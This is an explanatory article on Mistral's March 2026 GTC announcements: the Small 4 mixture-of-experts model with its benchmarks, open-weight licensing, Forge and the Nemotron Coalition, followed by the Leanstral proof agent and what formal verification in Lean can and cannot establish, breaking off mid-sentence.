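# Mistral's announcements at Nvidia GTC 2026: Small 4, Leanstral and the Nemotron Coalition

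## What Mistral announced at GTC in March 2026

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta, founded it in Paris in April 2023. It sells mainly to companies and governments, and is best known for models that anyone can download and run on their own machines. In March 2026, during Nvidia's GTC conference in California, Mistral announced four things within twenty-four hours: Mistral Small 4, a general-purpose model; Leanstral, a coding agent that writes proofs a computer can check; its founding membership of the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies Nvidia assembled to build open models; and Forge, a platform for organisations to train models on their own data.

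GTC is the main conference of Nvidia, whose chips most developers of large AI models use to train and run them. It began in 2009 as the GPU Technology Conference, a meeting for programmers of graphics processors, and has grown with the AI industry. Two weeks before the 2026 event, NVIDIA (2026) expected more than 30,000 people from over 190 countries to attend in San Jose from 16 to 19 March. The company had scheduled its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to give the keynote on the first morning, and Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, to join a discussion of open models in the online show beforehand.

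### The order of events

Three of the four announcements came on Monday 16 March and Forge came on Tuesday. Mistral AI's news feed lists the Leanstral post at 16:00 GMT on Monday, which was nine in the morning in San Jose and two hours before Huang's keynote. Huang then presented the coalition on stage, according to NVIDIA's running coverage of the conference (NVIDIA, 2026). Mistral's post about its partnership with Nvidia is listed at 20:00 GMT, the Small 4 post at 21:00, and the Forge post at 16:00 GMT on 17 March. All four times fall exactly on the hour, so Mistral probably scheduled the posts in advance, and they may have appeared a few minutes earlier or later.

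News reports disagree about when Forge launched. VentureBeat, a technology news site that interviewed Mistral's head of product before the launch, reported that it launched on Monday. But in the same article, VentureBeat wrote that Leanstral had come out "yesterday". Leanstral came out on Monday, so that would mean Forge launched on Tuesday. The date in Mistral's feed resolves the discrepancy.

### What a model is made of

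A language model is stored as a set of very large files of numbers, called parameters or weights. Each one sets how strongly one step of a long calculation affects the next. Small 4 has 119 billion parameters.

The model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a short word or a piece of a longer one. To write, it runs all the tokens so far through its weights to get a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. Companies that run models for others usually charge by the token. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) listed a price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At that rate, summarizing a 100,000-token report in 2,000 tokens costs about 1.6 cents.

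Developers set a model's weights by training it in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, they start with random weights and feed the model a huge amount of text. At each point the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal about language, facts and code, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

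Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers may train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training uses far less text than pre-training, but it determines whether the same base model becomes a chat assistant, a step-by-step reasoner or a specialist in one company's code.

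An agent is a model run in a loop with tools. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs the program, reads the error message and edits the file again, until the program works or the agent reaches a limit. Software separate from the model's weights runs the loop, carries out the model's commands and feeds the results back in. Mistral uses the name Leanstral both for a set of weights and for the agent created by running those weights inside Vibe, Mistral's coding tool.

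### Forge in brief

With Forge, Mistral sells this training process to other organisations. *Build AI models that know your enterprise*, the product page, lists preparing the data, pre-training on a customer's documents and code, post-training with reinforcement learning, testing, and running the finished model. Customers can train on Mistral's computers or on their own. Mistral's head of product, Elisa Salamanca, told VentureBeat that Mistral never sees the data of customers who use their own. Those customers pay a licence fee, and they can pay extra for Mistral researchers to work alongside their staff. One early customer, the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, had Mistral's coding model Codestral adapted to translate old code written in an in-house language that no public model had been trained on.

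Salamanca's argument for Forge was that simple fine-tuning gets a company as far as a prototype and then stops improving results. That is plausible for a case like Ericsson's, but at launch Mistral supported it only with anecdotes, not measurements. The market may also be small. AI Central's *Own Your Intelligence*, a newsletter article on the launch, cited an analysis by the research firm Futurum, which found a real but narrow group of buyers because common uses such as customer service do not need a specially trained model. Companies could not sign up on their own, and the product page directs them to "talk to an expert". At launch Forge worked only with Mistral's own models, including ones it gives away, such as Small 4.

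### Open source and open-weight

Mistral called Small 4 "fully open source" and Leanstral an open-source code agent. Both descriptions are accurate about the licence but leave out what Mistral has not released.

Mistral released the weights of Small 4 under Apache 2.0, a widely used software licence. A company can run the model on its own servers without telling or paying Mistral. It can also train the model further, keep the changed weights secret and sell the result, or host the unchanged model and charge by the token in competition with Mistral. If it passes the model on, it has to include the licence text, keep the copyright notices and mark the files it changed. The licence gives it no warranty and no right to use Mistral's trademarks, and it loses its patent rights under the licence if it sues someone on the ground that the model infringes a patent. Otherwise the permission is permanent,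 so the company could keep using its copy even if Mistral stopped offering Small 4.

These are wide permissions, and Mistral does not always grant them. When it released the weights of its much larger flagship, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026, it used its own licence. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, described this as an adapted version of the permissive MIT licence, under which the model is free to use until someone sells hosting of it. The firm in the example would therefore need a separate agreement to rent out Large 4. Mistral AI also called the model "open weight" rather than "open source" in its headline, *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*.

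The firm cannot find out what Small 4 or Large 4 was trained on. Mistral does not publish the training text, and no one can recover a list of documents from 119 billion parameters. So the firm cannot check whether the training data included a particular novel, a leaked medical record or the answers to a published test. It also cannot retrain the model without a source it objects to, or rebuild it from scratch, because it has neither the data nor the full recipe. Test scores are harder to trust as well, because a model that has already seen the answers will look better than it is, and outsiders cannot check for this directly.

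For ordinary software, the term "open source" has a clear meaning. Programmers write source code, a compiler turns it into a program, and anyone who has the source can study it, change it and rebuild the program. For a language model, the closest thing to source code is the training data and training code, and the weights are more like the finished program. On that reasoning, a company that publishes only weights has released the program but not the source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, takes roughly this view. It counts an AI system as open source only if the developer releases the code, the parameters and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

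The comparison with a compiled program is imperfect in a way that favours Mistral, because weights are easy to modify and a compiled program is very hard to modify. Developers who want to adapt a model normally start from the weights, since pre-training again would cost far too much. The weights and a permissive licence give someone building a product most of what open source is supposed to provide, but they give someone auditing the model much less. "Open-weight" is the accurate term for Small 4, Leanstral and Large 4, because it means that anyone can download a model's trained parameters, whether or not its developer publishes anything else.

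This complaint about Mistral predates the 2026 announcements. In *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source*, a Fortune interview from the previous year's GTC, Goldman (2025) noted that almost no open-weight company, Mistral included, publishes its training datasets, and that open-source purists therefore refuse to call their models open source. Mistral was then presenting itself as the most open company of its kind. It had put up a billboard beside a Silicon Valley motorway advertising that most of its models were "actually" open, a dig at Meta, whose licences were more restrictive. Some critics also accused Mistral of abandoning its principles because it released several models without public weights after partnering with Microsoft in 2024.

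Mensch replied to Goldman, "It's as open as you can be." He said Mistral shares the weights, the code for running them and many of its findings, but keeps some trade secrets because they are part of what it offers customers. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the training data and training code of its OLMo models, which Mistral does not. The claim is more convincing as an account of how much a company can share when its business depends on its skill at training models. A year after that interview, Mistral began selling its in-house training recipes through Forge, which supports this reading. Mistral probably also withholds its training data because publishing it would show copyright holders exactly which of their works it contains, a risk for every commercial developer.

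### What people could use on the day

Small 4 was available immediately. People could pay to use it on Mistral's servers, try it free on Nvidia's website, or download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. Mistral's minimum hardware for running the model was a set of data-centre machines, so the hosted versions were the practical options for most individuals.

Mistral AI released Leanstral in a similar way, publishing the weights under Apache 2.0, adding an agent mode to Vibe, and opening a free or nearly free API. It promised to keep the API highly accessible for a limited period while it gathered feedback. A technical report on how Mistral had trained the model was still to come, as was FLTEval, the set of test problems behind the scores in the announcement. On 16 March people could therefore try Leanstral on their own work but could not yet repeat Mistral's measurements.

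The Nemotron Coalition had no model to download when it was announced. In the press release, NVIDIA (2026) named eight founding members and described the coalition's first project, a base model that Mistral and Nvidia would develop together. Nvidia would then use it to build Nemotron 4, the next generation of its own open models. Nvidia gave no release date and cautioned, as listed companies routinely do, that its product plans were not a promise.

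| Announcement | What kind of thing it was | What people could use on 16 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | An open-weight model for chat, reasoning, images and code | The weights, Mistral's paid service, a free trial on Nvidia's website |
| Leanstral | An agent for writing proofs in the Lean 4 language, with its own open-weight model | The weights, the agent mode in Vibe, a free or nearly free connection for a limited period |
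| Seat in the Nemotron Coalition | A commitment to develop a base model with Nvidia | Nothing yet |

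## Mistral Small 4: one open-weight model in place of several

Small 4 combines chat, step-by-step reasoning, image reading and coding in one model. Mistral previously sold separate models for several of these jobs. Small 4 is about five times the size of earlier Mistral Small models but does less calculation per token, because it is a mixture of experts, a network design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks.

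### How a mixture of experts works

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, 36 of them in Small 4. Inside the stack, a token is a list of 4,096 numbers, which each layer adjusts slightly. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "it" can reflect what "it" refers to. Then a feed-forward block transforms each token's list separately. Feed-forward blocks hold most of a model's parameters, and in an ordinary "dense" model every token uses all of those parameters.

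Each layer of Small 4 has 128 feed-forward blocks side by side, known as experts. For every token, the layer carries out these steps:

1. A router, which is a small grid of weights, turns the token's 4,096 numbers into 128 scores, one for each expert.
2. The layer keeps the four experts with the highest scores and skips the other 124.
3. It rescales the four scores so that they add up to one.
4. The four experts each process the token, and the layer adds up their results in proportion to the scores. An expert with a score of 0.4 counts four times as much as one with 0.1.
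5. The layer adds the result of one more block, the shared expert, which processes every token. The total goes on to the next layer, where a different router makes a new selection.

There are about 10.7 million ways to pick four experts out of 128, so a layer can process two tokens very differently with the same amount of computation. Developers do not assign the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, despite the name. Training adjusts the routers and experts together, and it is often hard to describe what a particular expert does. The shared expert is included so that the other 128 do not each have to learn the processing common to all tokens.

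The design is common, and Mistral also used it for Leanstral. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues dozens of mixture-of-experts models from 2026, and most use between 3% and 10% of their parameters for each token. Small 4 uses about 5.5%. Many of the others have more experts, each of them smaller. Ling 3.0 Flash, a Chinese model of almost the same total size, uses 8 of its 512 experts at a time.

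### Why sources give 6, 6.5 or 8 billion active parameters

Active parameters are the parameters a model uses to process one token. At launch, Mistral AI said Small 4 had 6 billion, or 8 billion counting the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and the output layer, which turns the final numbers into probabilities. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Mistral Small 4* (2026), and Nvidia's model card, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026), both give 6.5 billion.

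Simple algebra shows how 6.5 billion fits with the total of 119 billion. Let *e* be the parameters in the 128 selectable experts across all layers, and let *s* be everything that runs for every token, both in billions:

*s* + *e* = 119

*s* + (4/128)*e* = 6.5

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (124/128)*e* = 112.5, so *e* is about 116 and *s* is about 3. Experts make up nearly all of the model, and the model leaves most of them unused for any given token.

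The model's dimensions lead to the same answer. They appear in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.mistral4.configuration*, a page of documentation for Nvidia's training software. Each expert consists of three grids of 4,096 by 2,048 numbers, or about 25.2 million parameters. Multiplying that by 128 experts and 36 layers gives 116 billion. The same method works for the other parts:

| Part of the model | Total parameters (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
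|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts | 116.0 | 3.6 |
| Shared experts | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attention and routers | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Embedding and output layers | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Sum | 119.0 | 6.6 |

The active count is 5.6 billion without the embedding and output layers, which rounds to Mistral's 6 billion. It is 6.6 billion with them, close to the 6.5 billion in the documentation. The 8 billion figure is harder to explain, because those two layers add only 1.1 billion. The image-processing component is also too small to explain it, since Hugging Face's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* lists 119.4 billion parameters in total, which leaves only about 0.4 billion for that component. The 8 billion may be a mistake, and 6.5 billion is the best figure to use.

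### Quick to run, large to store

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Small 4 therefore needs about 13 billion operations per token, compared with 238 billion for a dense model of the same size. It needs about a quarter as many as the first Small 3, which Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.0* describes as a 24-billion-parameter model.

The design does not save memory, because a server has to keep all the experts loaded. The routers make a new selection for every token, although The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight* described 6 billion parameters as active "per query". If the routers chose at random, a passage of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in each layer.

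Mistral released the weights at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, so they take up about 119GB. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, noted in a launch assessment included in OKX's *Mistral has released Mistral Small 4* that the weights do not fit on a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip with 80GB of memory. *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, a guide from the open-source project vLLM to running the model with its software, recommends two Nvidia H200 or B200 chips, which have more memory. Mistral also published a 4-bit version, which roughly halves the size of the weights but may reduce accuracy. That version runs on one B200 if the user accepts a shorter context, the amount of text the model can take into account at once.

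Small 4 has a maximum context of about 256,000 tokens, twice that of its predecessor, Small 3.2. Longer contexts use more memory because the server stores intermediate results for every token so far. Two H200 chips can run out of memory at the full length, according to vLLM, which suggests cutting the limit to half or a quarter.

Mistral's own minimum requirement of four HGX H100s, two HGX H200s or one DGX B200 looks much more demanding. HGX is Nvidia's name for a board with several chips on it, so four HGX H100s would mean at least 16 chips and well over a terabyte of memory. Mistral probably meant four H100 chips, which have 320GB in total. Nvidia lists test setups of one, two and four chips, which supports that reading.

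Small 4 takes up more storage than its name suggests. Simon Willison, a programmer who tests new models on his blog, called it a big release "despite the name" and found that the download was 242GB. That is about twice the size of the weights, probably because Mistral uploaded them in two file formats. Artificial Analysis classifies models of 4 to 40 billion parameters as small, and Small 4 as medium.

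The name makes more sense as a description of price. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich mittelgroßer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (40B-150B)*, a comparison of medium-sized open-weight models, lists Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, at about twelve times the average price of Small 4. Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters, only slightly more than Small 4, but it appears to use all of them for every token. Small 4 is therefore a small model for customers who pay by the token, but not for those who want to run it on their own machine. It is far too large for the good desktop graphics cards that could run Small 3 in compressed form.

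### Merging the product lines

Mistral introduced its three specialist lines within a year. Mistral AI's *Changelog* records the first Pixtral model, for images, in September 2024, the first Devstral, for coding agents, in May 2025, and the first Magistral, for step-by-step reasoning, in June 2025. Mistral presented Small 4 as its first model to combine all three. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.2* already describes the previous Small model as multimodal, meaning that it accepted images as well as text, so Small 4 added reasoning and stronger coding to the Small line.

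Customers can turn reasoning on or off for each request with a setting named reasoning_effort. The model answers straight away when this is set to "none" and writes out its working first when it is set to "high". Both settings use the same weights and the same amount of computation per token, but reasoning produces far more tokens. On the Intelligence Index, a set of tests that Artificial Analysis combines into one score, Small 4 scored 19 without reasoning and 27 with it, while its output rose about 13-fold, from about 4 million tokens to about 52 million.

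What Mistral described as "configurable reasoning effort" has only two settings, "none" and "high", which turn reasoning off or on. On launch day, Willison could not find the setting in the documentation for Mistral's paid service, but Mistral had documented it by 23 March. Mistral AI's *Reasoning* currently also tells developers to send the model's earlier reasoning back with each new message in a conversation, because the answers get much worse without it. Customers who use reasoning in long conversations therefore pay for more input as well as more output.

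A company that runs one model instead of several on its own servers has only one set of weights to install, secure and update. It can also use its chips more fully, because with separate models the coding model's chips may sit idle while users of the chat model wait. An agent can plan a task with reasoning on, then carry out the routine steps with reasoning off, without handing the conversation to a different model.

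Small 4 needs more memory than the three models it replaces combined. Small 3.2, Magistral Small and Devstral Small had 24 billion parameters each, so at 8 bits they took up about 72GB together, against 119GB for Small 4. A company that needed only one of them needs about five times as much memory to run Small 4.

Using one model for several jobs also makes it harder to change one thing at a time. A new version that writes better code may also answer customers in a different tone, so the company has to retest every use before it upgrades. Similarly, fine-tuning the model on a company's code can weaken it at other work. And someone still has to decide which requests should use reasoning, which used to be part of choosing a model.

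Rob May, who runs Neurometric, a marketplace for small language models, told VentureBeat that Small 4 was technically competitive and praised its flexibility. But he said it was entering a confusing market, where Mistral first had to persuade companies to test it. Small 4 simplified Mistral's own range but gave companies comparing suppliers one more model to consider.

Mistral withdrew the older models from its paid service, but Small 4 replaced only some of them. ChangeRadar's *Mistral*, which reproduces Mistral's retirement schedule, lists Small 4 as the replacement for Small 3.2, Magistral Small and Devstral Small 1.1. Customers using the larger specialist models (Magistral Medium, Devstral 2 and Pixtral Large) had to move to Medium 3.5. Mistral therefore replaced its specialist lines with two general models, and seems not to have considered Small 4 strong enough for the most demanding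 coding work.

### What Mistral measured

Mistral AI compared the speed of Small 4 with that of "Mistral Small 3". With the server set up for quick answers, Small 4 took 40% less time to complete a request. With the server set up to handle as many users as possible, it completed three times as many requests per second. These gains come from different setups, so a customer should not expect both at once. News reports described the first gain as "40 percent faster", which understates it, because taking 40% less time means running about 67% faster.

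The threefold gain is plausible, because Small 4 does about a quarter as much arithmetic per token as Small 3. But Mistral did not say how many chips it used, how long the requests were or which version of Small 3 it tested. Small 4 needs far more memory, so it may well have run on more chips. If it did, the gain per chip, which matters most for cost, was smaller. Mistral also released a small companion model that predicts the next few tokens so that Small 4 can check them all at once. This can speed up the output further, but Mistral did not say whether it used the companion model in the comparison.

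Mistral's other main claim was that Small 4 scores well with short answers, which saves customers time and money. It gave results from three tests with reasoning switched on: AA-LCR, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. The questions in AA-LCR, a test by Artificial Analysis, require a model to combine information from documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Mistral reported a score of 72% on AA-LCR, with an average output of 1,600 characters. Models from Alibaba's Qwen family needed 5,800 to 6,100 characters for comparable scores.

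LiveCodeBench tests models on problems from programming competitions. Mistral reported that Small 4 beat gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model of similar size, on this benchmark with 20% less output. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's charts also showed that two Qwen models scored higher than Small 4, and so did Anthropic's Claude Haiku even without reasoning.

VentureBeat also compared 2,100 characters for Small 4 with 23,600 for gpt-oss-120b, which is unfair because Small 4 had reasoning turned off and gpt-oss-120b always reasons. With reasoning on, Small 4 wrote 18,700 characters, about 20% fewer than gpt-oss-120b, as Mistral claimed. LiveCodeBench is also a poor guide to whether Small 4 can replace Devstral, because Devstral was designed to work through large existing codebases with tools, while the benchmark's competition problems are short and self-contained.

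### What independent tests found

Artificial Analysis also ran AA-LCR on Small 4 and got 44.7%, far below Mistral's 72%, according to Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis's data from April. The best model in the test's first results, OpenAI's o3, scored 69.3% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Mistral may have used different instructions, settings or grading. If it treated every model the same way, its ranking could still be right, but its 72% can't be reliably compared with scores from the public leaderboard.

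The launch assessment by Artificial Analysis compared Small 4 with three open-weight models of about the same total size, all with reasoning on:

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Intelligence Index, March 2026 | Output tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 6.5 | 27 | 52 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5.1 | 33 | 78 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 12 | 36 | 110 |
| Qwen3.5 122B (Alibaba) | 10 | 42 | 91 |

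Small 4 used a third fewer tokens than gpt-oss-120b and less than half as many as Nemotron 3 Super, which supports Mistral's claim about short outputs. The results do not support the claim that it matches gpt-oss-120b in quality, because OpenAI's model scored six points higher despite being seven months older and using fewer active parameters. Mistral had compared the two on three tests, while the index covers a wider range of tasks.

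Small 4 did better than the other three models on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers more than declining to answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, it scored −30, while the others scored between −40 and −50. All four still gave more wrong answers than right ones. On a test of reasoning about images, Small 4 scored 57%, well behind Qwen3.5 122B at 75%. The OpenAI and Nvidia models could not read images.

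Small 4 did well against Mistral's own models. It scored 27, the same as Magistral Medium 1.2, the larger of the two reasoning specialists, and beat the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, which scored 23. It also nearly matched Large 3 on a test of office tasks such as preparing documents and spreadsheets, where Small 3.2 had been far behind. The Decoder reports that Small 4 also equalled or beat both Magistral models in Mistral's internal tests. Mistral therefore seems to have merged its reasoning line into a general model without losing quality, though other companies' models of the same size were better.

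### Small 4 at the end of 2026

In November 2026 Mistral still sold Small 4 at its launch price and had not released a newer Small model. T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services arm, also offers Small 4 in its own service, with the same two reasoning settings.

By October, Small 4 had fallen well behind. Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 11 on a harder version of its index. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL led the medium-sized open-weight models with 26, and Ling-3.0-flash-VL, from the Chinese developer InclusionAI, had 25. The Nvidia model is a direct rival, with 120 billion parameters, image input and about the same price per token. It also produced text more than twice as fast, at 453 tokens per second against 183. The InclusionAI model uses only 5.5 billion active parameters, so a sparse design does not by itself explain Small 4's low score.

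An even harder version of the index followed in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4* gives the model a score of 4. The tests changed each time, so the fall from 27 to 11 to 4 does not mean that Small 4 got worse. Comparing it with similar models is more informative. In April it scored 27, against a median of 15 for open-weight models of its size. In November it scored about the same as the median, which also rounded to 4.

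In the November tests, Small 4 took an average of 1.7 minutes per task, against a median of 4.6 minutes for its class, and used less than half the typical number of tokens. It also had the shortest time per task of Mistral's models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. On the October version of Artificial Analysis' index, Small 4 scored 11 points and cost two cents per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the best models, scored 53 points at its highest setting and cost $3.26 per task.

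Small 4 is therefore best suited to simple, high-volume work, such as sorting messages or extracting figures from documents, where a company can check that the quality is good enough. Even for this work, it competes with GLM 5.3 Flash, which Mistral began offering on its own platform in October. That model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 18 billion active parameters and four times Small 4's maximum context. Mistral lists it at $0.15 per million input tokens, the same as Small 4, and $0.50 per million output tokens, ten cents less.

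## What it means to prove that code is correct

Leanstral, the other model Mistral released on 16 March, has a much narrower purpose than Small 4. It writes programs and proofs in Lean 4, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. In the announcement, Mistral looked forward to coding agents that "formally prove their implementations against strict specifications". People would state what they want and no longer have to debug machine-written code.

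A checked proof can rule out errors that no realistic amount of testing would find. But it only shows that a program meets its specification, and a program with a valid proof can still do the wrong thing in several ways.

### Specifications, theorems and proofs

A specification is an exact statement of what a program must do. "This function sorts a list" is too vague to prove. An exact version requires that each item in the output be no larger than the next, and that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a function that always returned an empty list would meet the specification.

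A theorem is a statement that has a proof. The proof is a series of steps that derives the statement from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms, which are basic assumptions. Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose for each other and skip the steps they find obvious. In a formal proof, every step follows a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof.

Leonardo de Moura, a computer scientist now at Amazon Web Services, started Lean in 2013. A non-profit, the Lean FRO, develops it. In June 2026 Lean's developers (2026) counted more than 250,000 installations and 270,000 theorems that volunteers had formalised. Lean is also a programming language, so people can write a program and a proof about it in the same file.

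Most programming languages give each value a type, such as whole number or text, and a type checker rejects a program that tries to multiply a number by a word. In Lean, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the proof by checking whether the value has that type.

Complete proofs are long, so people and models write short commands called tactics instead. The tactic `simp`, for example, simplifies an expression using known equations. Other parts of Lean expand the tactics into a complete proof and pass it to the kernel. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, or how many attempts failed first.

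### Testing, code review and type checking

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years, so testers try a sample. Fuzzing generates inputs automatically, which makes the sample much larger. But *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) points out that fuzzing detects only visible failures such as crashes. A function that quietly returns a wrong number can pass. A human reviewer might catch that error, but only by thinking of the right case.

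An ordinary type checker can verify only simple properties, though it does so for every input. It can guarantee that a function returns a whole number, but not that the number is two larger than the input. A formal proof can also cover every input, and the property it proves can be as detailed as its author likes.

The main obstacle has been the amount of work required. Klaus and colleagues, of the company Runtime Verification, note that two landmark projects, the seL4 operating system and the CompCert compiler, each took many person-years. An agent that writes the proofs could remove much of that work, which is the argument for building Leanstral.

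### Mistral's example: a program that adds two

Mistral's announcement includes a small theorem, named plus2_spec, about a toy programming language with assignments, if-statements and loops. The language comes from a university course that defines it in Rocq, another proof assistant, and Leanstral translated the definitions into Lean. Mistral then gave Leanstral some statements in Rocq without their proofs, and it translated and proved them.

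The program plus2 is a single instruction that sets X to X + 2. The theorem about it has six parts:

| Part of the theorem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(st : state)` | Let st be the memory before the run, meaning the value of every variable |
| `(n : Nat)` | Let n be any natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) |
| `(st' : state)` | Let st' be the memory after the run |
| `(h1 : st "X" = n)` | Assume that X was n before the run |
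| `(h2 : plus2 / st ⇒ st')` | Assume that plus2, started with memory st, finishes with memory st' |
| `st' "X" = n + 2` | Then X is n + 2 after the run |

The proof takes a few lines and has four steps:

1. Replace the name plus2 in h2 with the instruction it stands for.
2. Find the rule that produced the run. The language has seven rules for running programs, and only the one for assignments fits.
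3. Apply that rule. It makes st' a copy of st in which X has a new value, the result of calculating X + 2 in the old memory.
4. Use h1. X was n in the old memory, so its new value is n + 2.

This covers every starting memory and every n at once. But the specification is looser than the comment in the code, which describes the theorem as showing that plus2 "correctly adds 2 to variable X". A program that added 2 to X and set every other variable to zero would also satisfy the specification. So would a program that ran forever, because h2 assumes that the run finishes, and a run that never finishes has no final memory in which X could have the wrong value.

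A stricter specification would add that the other variables keep their values and that the program always finishes. These additions are unnecessary for a one-instruction program that anyone can read, but they matter for the use Mistral has in mind, where people rely on the specification instead of reading the program.

### The argument from proof to working code

Suppose an agent writes a program and proves a theorem about it in Lean, and the user concludes that the program does what they wanted. The conclusion depends on four premises:

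1. The specification matches what the user wants.
2. The Lean text matches the program that runs.
3. The proof has no gaps and adds no assumptions.
4. The kernel accepts only valid proofs.

### Matching the specification to the intention

Mistral drew the problems in FLTEval from a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, led by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. His blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) gives a short example of a wrong specification. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version in his example covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

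People usually notice this kind of mistake, because a false statement can't be proved, so the agent would fail and someone would investigate. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous.

*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately constructs a formal statement that looks like Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but is weaker. The statement replaces the equation with a subtraction that must give zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so the primes 3 and 3 pass for every even target of 6 or more. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true. But of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis checked, 3 and 3 add up to only one, the number 6.

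Even a short statement can depend on many definitions. Buzzard describes a proof by the AI company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That view is reasonable for random errors in the definitions, which would probably make the theorem false, but the proof is weaker evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

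Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have made a broader objection since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued against program verification. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton repeat that people come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it. They also list specification among three fatal problems with automated proof.

Their objection is weakest where the specification is much shorter than the program. Lean's developers describe an AI that rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. This one-line specification covers a large amount of code, and everyone who compresses files wants it to be true. It is incomplete, since a program that left every file at its original size could satisfy it. It also does not cover files that the compressor did not produce, such as damaged or malicious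 downloads.

The specification is also less reliable if the agent writes it. In a bug-finding system that Mistral later built with Leanstral 1.5, the model inferred the programmer's intention from the code and wrote the properties itself, according to i-SCOOP, a business technology site. Mistral reported that only 11 of the 47 violations the system flagged pointed to genuine bugs. A model that infers the specification from faulty code may also make the opposite error and include the fault in the specification, which is harder to see.

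In *MAGENTA*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) used Leanstral 1.5 to prove answers to competition problems, and had a second language model check whether each Lean statement matched the original question. They found this check essential for preventing false certificates. Because the second model can also make mistakes, they call the result a "soft" certificate.

No such check can be perfect in general. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, proved that, because prose is ambiguous, faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. The result concerns all possible texts, so a person may still be able to check one short specification. They also found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to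 the prose proof published with it. A valid Lean proof supports only the Lean statement, so the accompanying prose needs a separate check.

### Matching the Lean text to the running program

A Lean proof is about definitions written in Lean. The theorem in Mistral's example holds for every *n*, but its plus2 exists only as a description of an instruction in a toy language, where numbers have no upper limit. Real programs often store whole numbers in 64 bits, and adding 2 to either of the two largest values goes past the maximum. By default, the same addition in Rust, a language popular for fast and secure software, would crash in a test build and wrap round to 0 or 1 in a release build.

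Aeneas translates Rust into Lean so that people can prove things about real code. A companion program, Charon, first converts the Rust into a simpler intermediate language. Aeneas then turns each Rust function into a Lean function that can return a value, fail with an error, or never finish. A proof that the function works therefore has to rule out the last two. A Rust version of plus2_spec would need the extra assumption that *n* is at most 2⁶⁴ − 3.

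Aeneas also uses Rust's strict rules about which part of a program may change which data. The Rust compiler already enforces these rules, so the Lean proofs do not need to track memory. According to Lean's developers, Microsoft uses Aeneas to verify the code of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, as its engineers wrote it.

Klaus and colleagues ran into several limits when they applied Aeneas to cryptographic code:

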